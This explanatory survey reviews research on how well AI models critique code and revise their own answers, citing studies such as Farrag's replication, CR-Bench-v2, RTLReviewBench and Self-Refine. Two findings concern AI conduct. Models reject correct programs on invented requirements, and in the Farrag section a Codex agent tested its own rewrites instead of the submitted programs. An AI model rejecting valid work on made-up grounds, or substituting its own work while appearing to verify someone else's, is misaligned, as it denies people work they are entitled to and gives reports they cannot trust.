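# How well generative AI models critique work and suggest improvements

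## What counts as good advice and how it is scored

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, code or images in response to a written request. The best known, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are large language models, which learned from very large amounts of text. People use them to write and, increasingly, to criticise work. A programmer asks a model to review a change before it goes into a product, a scientist asks for objections to a draft, and an office worker asks where they lose time during the day. Most research on the quality of this advice concerns computer code, because anyone can check a claim about a program by running it. A critique states what is wrong with a piece of work, with or without proposing a fix. A suggestion proposes a change to the work or to how people do it, and it counts as an improvement only if it makes the work better by a stated test and breaks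 nothing.

A short function shows what such advice looks like. The function should compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. It comes from QuixBugs, a collection of 40 small faulty programs on which researchers test repair tools. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder after dividing `a` by `b`. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave the `gcd` function to Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in November of that year. The model rejected the function and explained that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which then calls itself with the same arguments forever. Its fix made the remainder the second argument. The repaired function returned 7 and passed the QuixBugs tests.

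Any evidence about AI advice has to show whether the stated problem is real, whether it matters, whether the fix works, and what the reviewer missed. That is easy to show for this function, because the endless loop is real, it occurs in every call whose second number is not zero, the fix passes, and four lines leave little to overlook. Much other advice is harder to judge. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) sorts the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. They included unstated requirements, crashes imagined without evidence, and complaints about speed where speed was not part of the task. Even a real fault may hardly matter, since some programs in Farrag's study fail only at a numeric limit, for instance when a whole number outgrows the space Java reserves for it.

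### Judging, explaining and improving

A reviewer may be able to tell that work is wrong without being able to say why, or to say why without being able to suggest anything better. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) drew a similar distinction between producing an answer, recognising that an answer is wrong, and explaining the flaw. For many tasks, they expected recognising a wrong answer to be at least as easy as producing an answer. They also expected some flaws to be easier to sense than to explain, just as people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to say why a certain cat is not a dog. Explaining a flaw can be easier or harder than producing a good answer. Faulting a poor story plot is easier than writing a good one, but someone may know how to smile for a camera and be unable to say why another person's smile looks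 false.

Haiku's review of the divisor function contained a verdict, an explanation and a fix. To score them, Farrag compared the verdict with the program's label, asked another model whether the explanation pointed to the planted fault, and ran the fix. A review can score well on one part and badly on another. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the open-source project PostHog that stored names in fields of at most 200 characters. A human reviewer and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, both noticed that longer text would not fit. The human proposed a type of field without that limit. Claude Code proposed a higher limit or a note in the documentation, which leaves the underlying problem in place. For similar reasons, *CriticEval* (2024), a test of models as critics, scores feedback and correction separately, and its list of failures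 includes revisions that improve on the original but still fall short of the reference answer.

It also matters whether anyone already knew that something was wrong. For *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT the same divisor function in the winter of 2022–23 and asked whether it had a bug and how to fix it. None of four attempts produced the right fix, and in the conversation the researchers printed, ChatGPT replied that the function appeared to be correct. When they gave it the error message and an input on which the function failed, ChatGPT explained the endless loop and wrote a working version. Across all 40 QuixBugs programs, such hints raised the number of repairs from 19 to 31.

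The distinction still applies, though that model is long out of date. A person who brings a failing input has already shown that the problem is real, and usually that it matters. When a model volunteers advice, none of the four questions has been answered beforehand, so a high repair rate on known bugs is poor evidence of how many of the model's unprompted warnings are true.

### Precision, recall and false rejection

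Suppose that a reviewer reads 100 functions, of which ten contain one fault each and 90 are correct. The counts below are invented.

| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct functions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- Precision is the share of reported problems that are real: 8 / (8 + 9) = 47%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports: 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%.
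- The false rejection rate is the share of correct pieces of work that the reviewer declares faulty: 9 / (9 + 81) = 10%.

A false alarm is a reported problem that is not one, and this reviewer raised nine. Nine looks small beside 90 correct functions and large beside 17 reports, so a reviewer with a false rejection rate of only 10% can still be wrong more than half the time it speaks up. How often depends on how common faults are. If p is the share of faulty work, R the recall and F the false rejection rate, then

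precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

With R = 80% and F = 10% as before, precision is 47% when a tenth of the functions are faulty, 77% when three tenths are, and 89% when half are. Benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models, often pair each correct program with a faulty one. Precision measured on such a set would overstate the precision of any reviewer that mostly checks sound work in everyday use.

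There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. A reviewer who makes a single safe remark can reach 100% precision while missing most of the faults, and one who flags all 100 functions reaches 100% recall but only 10% precision. Many studies therefore combine the two in a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.59 for the table above.

Studies that score only verdicts give credit even when the reviewer rejects a faulty function for the wrong reason, so they are less strict than studies that score individual comments. Studies also differ in what they call a false negative. Jin and Chen asked models whether a program was correct, so they call rejecting a correct program a false negative. A study that asks models to find faults would call the same error a false positive.

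### Four substitutes for the truth

Programmers work on shared code and seldom ask for a verdict on an isolated function. To change the code, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a title and a description. Other people then review it before the project accepts it, a process called code review. They see which lines the change adds and removes and leave comments, and the author answers and revises until someone merges the change into the main code or drops it. An AI reviewer is usually a bot that posts comments soon after the pull request opens. Nobody knows in advance how many faults the change contains, so filling in a table like the one above requires some substitute for that knowledge.

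Known errors are one substitute. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a model to insert 150 errors into 30 pieces of work and record the location and correct answer for each. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that open-source Python projects had fixed and traced the repaired lines back to the pull requests that introduced them. This gave them 584 old pull requests, each with one known defect.

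A list of known errors can omit real ones. If a reviewer in the planted-error study finds a genuine fault that was there before the planting, it counts as a false alarm. Measured precision is then too low, and measured recall is too high because its denominator leaves out the unlisted faults. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much such a list misses, using 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. At least three independent families of tools agreed on 41 concerns that were not on the list. Some of the 41 may not be real issues, but the agreement suggests that the list is incomplete. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figure because a comment outside the reference list may be valid.

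Benchmark labels can also be wrong. Farrag confirmed defects in 79 programs that the benchmarks counted as correct and that had passed a first audit. Correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rate for reviews with an explanation and a fix from 16.0% to 5.9%, with no change in the models' answers. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit still count as correct, the rate is 8.7%. Farrag focused the search for defects on programs that a model had rejected, so the corrected rates may be somewhat too low.

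Running the code gives a firmer answer to whether a fix works. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues extended this idea to review comments in a benchmark called c-CRAB. They turned human reviewers' remarks into small tests that fail on the original code and pass once the remark has been addressed. A programming agent then revises the code using only the AI reviewer's comments, and the AI reviewer gets credit if the test passes. The method covers only comments that can be turned into tests. Of 1,313 human comments, 234 remained after filtering, and 192 of the resulting tests inspect the text of the code instead of its behaviour. The PostHog test looks for one particular type of field, so a different fix fails even if it works. Tests can also be broken. Farrag found that the released tests for MBPP, a common set of small Python tasks, defined their checks but never called them, so every program that loaded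 passed, including 252 faulty ones.

A third way to score advice is by what the recipient does with it, which is the easiest evidence to collect in bulk. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues gather pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub every day and have examined more than 500,000. A suggestion counts as right if the developer later makes a matching change, and a language model decides whether the change matches. Precision here is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of the issues developers fixed that the tool had raised. The table uses the same two names for different quantities. A valid suggestion that the developer postpones counts as wrong, and a fault that both the developer and the tool overlooked is not counted at all. More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the bot's review, which may only mean that nobody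 read it, and the default scores leave these cases out. Visible reactions can also be ambiguous, because a developer may mark a comment as resolved without adopting the change. Most of the benchmark's authors work for the company that maintains it, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

The last way to score advice is by opinion, which is the only method that can handle comments about design or clarity, because flaws in these rarely make a program fail. But experts disagree with each other. When Pereira and colleagues had three experienced developers label the same 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is full agreement. Many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. This costs far less, but some judges give more generous scores than others.

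A tool's rank can depend on the yardstick used. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ranked 11 review tools by developers' behaviour and again by the experts' list. For precision, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, though with so few tools the true value could lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.94. For F1, the correlation was −0.05, or almost none. A claim that one tool's warnings are more often worth reading therefore has some chance of holding under another yardstick, but a claim that a tool is the best overall has much less.

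### From matching words to checking substance

For years, researchers commonly scored AI review comments more simply, by comparing their wording with a human reviewer's comments on the same code. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025, of which 60 did not use large language models and 44 did. In the older work, researchers often had systems make predictions, such as whether a project would accept a change, and counted the correct answers. In the newer work, systems mostly review code by commenting on a change or by finding and classifying its problems. Such tasks appear in 22 of the 31 newer datasets, compared with 14 of the 60 older ones. Written comments are harder to score than predictions, so researchers usually used a similarity score such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words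 a text shares with a reference.

Word-overlap scores can be too low or too high. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe a pull request in which a human reviewer warned that a function would crash on the input `[1]` because it looked inside an element before checking that the element was a list. OpenAI's agent Codex raised the same concern in different words. Its comment had a BLEU score of 0.00, but a programming agent that followed the comment fixed the fault. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. A tool wrote "stringbuilder?" where the human had written "swallow?", and the word-overlap score was too high for a comment that people gave the lowest mark.

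*Automating Code Review* (2025), a systematic review of the field, raises a deeper objection to scoring comments by their similarity to human ones: a model may notice a real problem that the human missed, and then there is no human comment to compare with. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) shows the size of the resulting error. Across the systems it covers, the first comment generated scored between 1% and 12% on BLEU, but in the studies that used human inspectors, the inspectors judged about half of the comments valid.

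Model judges now do part of this work, but a survey by Khan and colleagues found that most benchmarks that use them do not report how well the judge agrees with human experts. Studies with human raters often omit the number of raters, their expertise or the rules they followed. The survey recommends several reference reviews for each change, a published comparison of every model judge with experts, and tests that build and run the revised code. It found no code revision benchmarks that reported whether the revised programs compiled or passed their tests. The survey's search ended in December 2025, and Farrag, as well as Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, have begun to address this by running the code that followed from a review.

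## Tests on code with known defects

Researchers test AI reviewers on known defects both in short programs with a written requirement and in changes to real projects, and the reviewers do much better on the short programs. In tests published in November 2026, six models flagged about 99% of faulty short programs, while the best systems in a test on real pull requests found about a third of the known bugs.

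### Short programs

Jin and Chen's 2026 study of code reviewers used pairs of short Python programs written to the same requirement, one correct and one with a bug. Five models judged the programs under three prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. Farrag averaged the published results and found that the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix.

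Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8, MiMo V2.6 and DeepSeek V4.1. The replication added Java programs. Before testing the models, Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests for its task and excluded those that did not compile, could not be assessed, or behaved differently from their label. This left 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. After the models had answered, a second check removed the 79 programs mentioned in the previous section that were labelled correct but had defects.

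One of the programs that this second check removed is supposed to return the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, which is wrong because the factorial of 6 is 720, and 720 is not divisible by 7. A model that rejects this program is right, but the original benchmark would have counted the rejection as an error.

| Share of programs | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
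|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, labels after the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Correct programs rejected, labels after the second check | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Farrag treats the first row as the main result and the second as a sensitivity analysis. In both rows, asking for more than a verdict leads to some extra false rejections and hardly changes the number of missed bugs. Models differed widely. With the first audit's labels and the longest prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Larger or stronger models within a family seem to reject fewer correct programs. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, while Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

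Label errors explain only a small part of the difference between the replication and the original study. When Farrag scored the new answers the same way Jin and Chen did, with the mislabelled programs included, the six models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs under the longest prompt, compared with 60.7% in the original. Newer models are the most likely explanation for the rest, but the replication cannot show how much each change contributed, because the sampling settings, the system prompt and the method of accessing the models also changed, and the original paper and its code list different versions of two models. The relative effect of the prompt changed less. Asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 in the replication.

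The longest prompt causes more false alarms, but it also gives programmers an explanation and a proposed fix to check. Under this prompt, the models correctly rejected buggy programs 3,643 times. Model judges found that the explanation identified the planted fault in 99.5% of these reviews. The proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of them, or 85.1% on the two strictest test suites. Fixes are riskier when the program needs none. Of the fixes proposed for programs presumed correct, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run, and the figure rises to 28.9% when programs that later proved defective are excluded.

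Jin and Chen had proposed using a model's suggested fix to test its objection to a program. Their filter runs the submitted program and the fix on the available tests and on newly generated inputs. It withdraws the rejection if the two behave alike, or if the fix fails where the original works. In their study, this removed more than half of the false rejections on every benchmark. In Farrag's, it removed 62 of 195. Many of the remaining rejections had more basis than the label "false" suggests. Farrag replayed 82 cases in which the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs, and in 64 of them the requirement allowed the input that produced the difference. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64 cases and the program's in two.

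Being allowed to run code did not by itself make a model a more careful reviewer. Farrag also gave 300 of the Python programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%, about twice the average rate for the six models on the same tasks without tools. The reason may be that Codex rarely ran the submitted program. According to the session logs, it issued commands in 171 sessions, and in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite. Such a test can show that the rewrite works, but not whether the submitted program was broken.

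### Hardware modules

Models differ even more when reviewing hardware designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Most of the faulty modules were real failed attempts by models that write Verilog, and simulation confirmed every label. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. That low miss rate is weak evidence of a good reviewer, because the same models wrongly rejected between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 58.8% (the older GPT-4.1) of the correct modules. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 28.9%.

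The mistaken rejections resemble those Jin and Chen catalogued for Python. Models misapplied Verilog's rules about the width of numbers, invented requirements about timing or reset behaviour, and objected to constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, a later version of the language. Models also gave false reasons for some correct verdicts. Model judges, with a human check, found that 94% of the correct detections named the real defect, but the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the faulty modules faulty and explained only 41% correctly.

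The weaker models did better when the answer form asked for the reason before the verdict and for a step-by-step trace. The default form asked for the verdict first, and in 15 answers the model's reasoning then led to the opposite verdict. Google's Gemma 4, for instance, declared a module correct, then explained that it computed XOR when the specification asked for XNOR, the opposite function. The changed form raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. Asking for a trace while keeping the verdict first had no effect. These results are compatible with Farrag's finding that explanations increase false rejections, because Mahmud's models gave a reason under both forms and the comparison concerns when they gave it. Taking the majority verdict from five answers by the same model did not help either. All five agreed on 93–94% of the modules, so the errors were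 not random slips.

Mahmud also tested whether artificial bugs are a fair substitute for real ones. For this test, 42 of the designs had a second faulty version, made by a single mechanical change such as swapping an operator. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Tests with planted errors therefore probably make reviewers look somewhat better than they are, at least when the planted error is a single visible slip.

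### How many warnings are real

Farrag's rates give a more realistic version of the invented table in the previous section. With an explanation and a fix, the models detected 99.2% of buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones. This version of the table assumes that both rates stay the same whatever share of the 100 submissions is buggy.

| Buggy programs per 100 | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that are buggy |
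|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |

When one program in 100 is buggy, almost six warnings in seven are false. The reviewer already misses practically no buggy programs, so better detection could barely improve this. For half of the warnings to be correct at that bug rate, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 1%. The results also depend on the choice of labels. With the first audit's false rejection rate of 16.0%, only 41% of flagged programs would be buggy when ten in 100 are, and 6% when one in 100 is.

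The rows near the top of the table apply to a team that runs a model on new, untested code. If the code has been in use for years, the rows near the bottom probably apply, and most of the problems the same model reports will be false alarms.

### Tracing a bug back to its pull request

Pereira and colleagues took the known bugs in CR-Bench-v2 from SWE-Bench, a collection of 2,294 problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with the change that resolved it. One report concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django lets a programmer index a group of database columns, which speeds up searches, and also require each combination of their values to be unique. When a programmer did both for the same columns, deleting the index caused a crash, because Django looked for the index and found two matches. The fix made Django ignore the uniqueness rule when looking for the index.

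The researchers turned such a report into a review task in five steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 read the report and the repair and judged whether a more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented the problem. Requests for new features and the like dropped out here.
2. For each line that the repair altered, the command `git blame` gave the last commit, or saved change, that had touched it.
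3. GitHub's records linked those commits to pull requests. For the Django crash, this led to pull request 8432.
4. The researchers kept the case only if all the lines led to a single pull request.
5. Claude wrote a short description of the bug to serve as the reference comment, and labelled its type and severity.

This left 584 cases, including 174 from a part of SWE-Bench that people had checked by hand. The published results cover only those 174 cases, 63 of which are from Django.

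The second step is the weak point, because the last person to change a line did not necessarily break it. Yang, He and colleagues used the same technique for a similar benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), then had a model check whether each blamed change had introduced the bug. Of 1,168 links, 736 passed this check. The Django case may be an example of the problem. One AI reviewer's comment mentions set literals and dict comprehensions "used throughout this PR", which sounds like a syntax cleanup. If it was, the bug may be older, and a reviewer who didn't mention it did nothing wrong. Some of the misses in CR-Bench-v2 could be of this kind, but the published results do not show how many.

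Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial review tool, and four models that could not run code or open other files. In the single-pass condition, a model read the code change once and listed possible problems. In the other condition, it then reread the change and revised its list, a form of self-critique. Three model judges assessed whether any comment described the known bug and whether each remaining comment was a valid suggestion or noise. The figures are averages over the judges.

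| System | Known bugs found, single pass | Known bugs found, with self-revision | Useful comments (self-revision where available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | – | 78.0% |

Self-revision helped every model under every judge, but the gain for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance. Some gain in detection is unsurprising, because the second-pass prompt included a warning that the model had probably missed important bugs and an instruction to keep an issue when in doubt. The share of useful comments also rose slightly for all four models, although such a prompt could have lowered it.

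Most of Gemini Code Assist's comments were reasonable, but it found only one in twelve known bugs. A high share of useful comments is therefore weak evidence that a tool detects bugs well, since a team that reads only the comments would not see the bugs the tool missed.

The usefulness figures are also uncertain, because they depend heavily on which model is the judge. The judges were told to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, and they applied this instruction very differently. For the same single-pass comments by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%. Their detection figures for those comments were much closer, from 21.3% to 25.9%, evidently because it is easier to judge whether a comment describes a particular bug than whether it is worth a programmer's time.

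### More context and longer lists of issues

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, reviewed code less well when given more context. The models were tested against comments that human reviewers had made on 100 pull requests. Given only the change and a short summary, they found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. Kumar then added information about the surrounding code, and after that an outline of the tests. With all of this material, every model did worse on a combined score for detection, precision and fabrication than it had with only the change and summary. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122. The largest drops for Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 were on issues that require knowledge of the surrounding code, which the extra material should have made easier to find.

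Kumar attributes the drop to attention, arguing that the models lose track of which lines changed once other code surrounds them. The extra context may instead have pushed out parts of the change itself. All three versions of the input were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text), and the changed code was meant to take up about 40% of that space once the other material was included. The result is a reason to avoid crowding a short prompt with context, but it is less informative about current agents that can choose which files to open.

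Letting a model search for its own context can change how many comments it makes. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received only the code change with the same models inside Claude Code, which searches the project for itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 42.9% of the listed issues from the change alone, with a precision of 8.7%. Inside Claude Code it found 10.1%, with a precision of 39.9%, because it made about one-twentieth as many comments. Despite this difference, its F1 score rose only from 14.5% to 16.1%. The four other models also lost most of their recall in Claude Code, but without a comparable gain in precision.

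The same benchmark lists 1,505 issues from 200 pull requests, all verified by software engineers. The original human reviews raised only 391 of these issues, and models proposed the other 1,114. Because the models under test helped to write the list, it may favour the kinds of issues that models notice.

### Reviews over several rounds

Real code reviews rarely end after one round, and someone has to track which problems are still open as the author revises the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 multi-round reviews in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds each. In each round, a model was given the current change and the discussion so far, and had to list the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

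Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest of seven models, with an F1 of 0.55 (58% precision and 63% recall). That recall is about twice the detection rate in CR-Bench-v2, but the task is different. The answer key contains issues that human reviewers raised, and from the second round on, the model has already read some of them in the preceding discussion. About a third of the issues in the key concern naming, comments, documentation or layout and would not make a program fail.

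Even with that help, most models got worse as the review went on. Haiku 4.5 fell from an F1 of 0.65 in the second round to 0.48 in the seventh, while GPT-5.2 held up better. Zheng and colleagues sorted the false alarms by cause. The largest group, 32.5%, were defects that the developer had already fixed but the model reported again as new. Another 27.8% were optional improvements or speculation presented as defects, and 22.4% came from ignorance of the project's conventions. The most common cause of misses was that the model stopped mentioning a problem nobody had fixed. In 6.5% of misses, the model had accepted the developer's assurance that there was no problem.

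When a model repeats a comment that a programmer has already dealt with, the programmer is likely to find it more irritating than an ordinary false alarm. Tests on isolated programs cannot reveal this error because those programs have no earlier review comments.

### Why pull requests are harder

Models have now beaten the earlier best result for pull requests, which was a third of known bugs. Yang and colleagues tested models released up to July 2026 on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had one known bug, which a human had either caught in review or fixed later. The models worked as agents that could search the project and run code, and nobody told them that a bug was there. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

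The low figure in CR-Bench-v2 is therefore due in large part to the age of the models. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, which found 33.4% of the bugs that had escaped human review in Yang's test and 33.7% with self-revision in Pereira's. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the escaped bugs in Yang's test. The two tests differ in their projects, prompts and tools, so the close match between GPT-5-mini's results may be partly luck. But it suggests that the tests are about equally hard, and that finding about a third of the bugs is typical of models of GPT-5.2's generation.

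Part of the improvement comes from listing more findings. Opus 5 listed about six per review and Opus 4.6 a little over two. If only the first finding in each review is counted, the detection rates are 42% and 36%, a gain of six points instead of 24. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the other findings were false, so it is unknown how many false findings the longer lists add. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques from CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, identified more bugs but also included more invented ones. Farrag, citing their work, adds that long critiques dwell on trivial issues.

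Newer models close only part of the gap. Even when allowed to report ten findings, Opus 5 missed 31% of the escaped bugs, while much smaller models miss about 1% of buggy short programs. This is partly because the pull requests are larger. The hardware modules had 6 to 134 lines, whereas the median pull request in Yang's test changed 189 lines in a project of thousands of files. The detection rate fell markedly as changes grew, and fell further when a change mixed source code with tests and configuration.

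A reviewer of a short program also has everything needed to judge it, namely the requirement and the complete function. A pull request's description covers the intended change but seldom what that change might break elsewhere. In Yang's data, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Such bugs made up 46% of the open-source bugs but only 23% of those in 800 further tasks from two large private code bases, where the same agents did considerably worse. Models also cannot have seen the private code in training, whereas the exercises in the short-program tests have been public for years.

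The choice of bugs also affects the results. Half of Yang's cases are bugs that human reviewers had let through, and every bug in CR-Bench-v2 got into the project, so these bugs are presumably harder to find than average. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those they had let through.

Each pull request has only one bug on the list, so a reviewer who reports two other genuine faults but misses that one scores zero. This makes the detection rate a poor measure of how much good a review does, though it is still a fair measure of how safe it would be to rely on the review alone. Yang and colleagues found that human review and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, more than either caught separately. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the agents were better at spotting severe bugs.

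### Vendors' own benchmarks

Companies that sell review tools also publish detection rates, often much higher ones. Jai (2026) surveyed these companies' benchmarks in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, written for DeepSource, which sells such a tool and has published its own benchmark. Jai found that every vendor with a published benchmark ranked first in its own.

Greptile, one of these companies, reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs in 50 pull requests from five well-known projects. Its competitor Augment Code later tested tools on 50 pull requests from the same five projects. In that test, Greptile's recall was 45%, and Augment's own tool led with 55% (Utture, 2025, *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*).

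Fifty cases is a small sample, but chance alone does not explain the difference, because a tool that finds 41 of 50 bugs has a true detection rate somewhere between 69% and 90%. The two tests used different answer keys. Greptile's had one known bug per pull request. Augment's staff reviewed the pull requests by hand, added issues they considered missing and adjusted the severity of others. A longer list lowers the recall of any tool that does not find the additions, and Augment decided what to add partly by looking at what the tools had reported. The products may also have changed between the two runs. Both numbers may be correct, because they measure different things, but each company did best in the test it designed.

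The figures for tools that Augment does not sell are perhaps more informative, although they come from the same list. Anthropic's Claude Code found 51% of the issues with a precision of 23%, while OpenAI's Codex found 29% with a precision of 68%. A buyer who compared only the number of bugs found would choose Claude Code, but would then have to read three or four unmatched comments for every one that matched a listed issue.

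## Experiments in which models review their own work

The reviewers in the previous tests mostly judged others' work. People also ask a model to check what it has just written, which is called self-critique. The model usually writes a draft, criticises it, and revises it using the critique. It repeats the criticism and revision until it finds nothing more to change or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

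In a small example from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model was asked for code that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N, and it wrote a loop that added them one by one. It then criticized the loop as slow and proposed the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the revised function. The revision is an improvement because it returns the same sum in far fewer steps.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

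A second look can also ruin a correct answer. Accuracy after revision is therefore the accuracy before it, plus the share of answers that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, published both shares for several ways of revising. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their percentages correspond to 98 puzzles, and one round of the Self-Refine loop gave these counts:

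| Model | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 11 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 27 | 11 | 33 |
| o3-mini | 85 | 11 | 11 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 5 | 37 | 51 |

GPT-4o ended with 16 more correct answers than it started with, and GPT-4o mini ended with 13 fewer. Yet both models changed a similar share of their correct answers to wrong ones (11 of 17, or 65%, for GPT-4o and 24 of 38, or 63%, for GPT-4o mini). GPT-4o did correct a larger share of its wrong answers (33% against 18%), but it also had few correct answers to lose. If it had started with 38 correct answers and the same two rates had applied, it would have ended with about 33, or about five fewer.

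If a is the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a)r − ab.

A model that is right half the time becomes more accurate by reviewing its answers if it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. At 90% accuracy, the share it corrects has to be more than nine times the share it spoils, because it has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. Better models therefore need to be much more selective about what they change. A similar imbalance makes most of a code reviewer's warnings false when faults are rare.

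### Early gains and later corrections

In 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* looked for flaws that a model can detect but does not state. The researchers had trained OpenAI models to summarise passages and to criticise the summaries. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's estimate of whether each contained a flaw or its written critiques, which people rated for severity. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. This may be because the models detected flaws that they did not state. The estimates may also have relied on indirect signs, such as a writing style that the model associated with weaker summaries. On simple addition, the critiques did better than the estimates.

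The same researchers found that revision improved the summaries of larger models and did little for small ones. Revising with a critique produced better summaries than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful.

Madaan and colleagues reported much larger gains, about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the gains varied greatly between tasks. When raters compared replies in a conversation, they preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6% of cases and its first reply in 25.4%. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was that everything looked good, so it had almost nothing to act on.

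When revision improved the work, the improvement did not always come from the critique. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs on its first attempt, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% with generic advice to be more efficient, and 27.5% with specific criticism. Specific criticism mattered far more in reversing the sentiment of a review. The score was 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic advice and zero without feedback.

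Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found three faults in how researchers had measured such gains. The most serious was that some experiments used the correct answers to end the revision as soon as the model was right, so no right answer could become wrong. In the formula above, this sets b to zero. The next table shows the results of up to two rounds with and without this help.

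| Model and test | First answer | Loop stopped by correct answers | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
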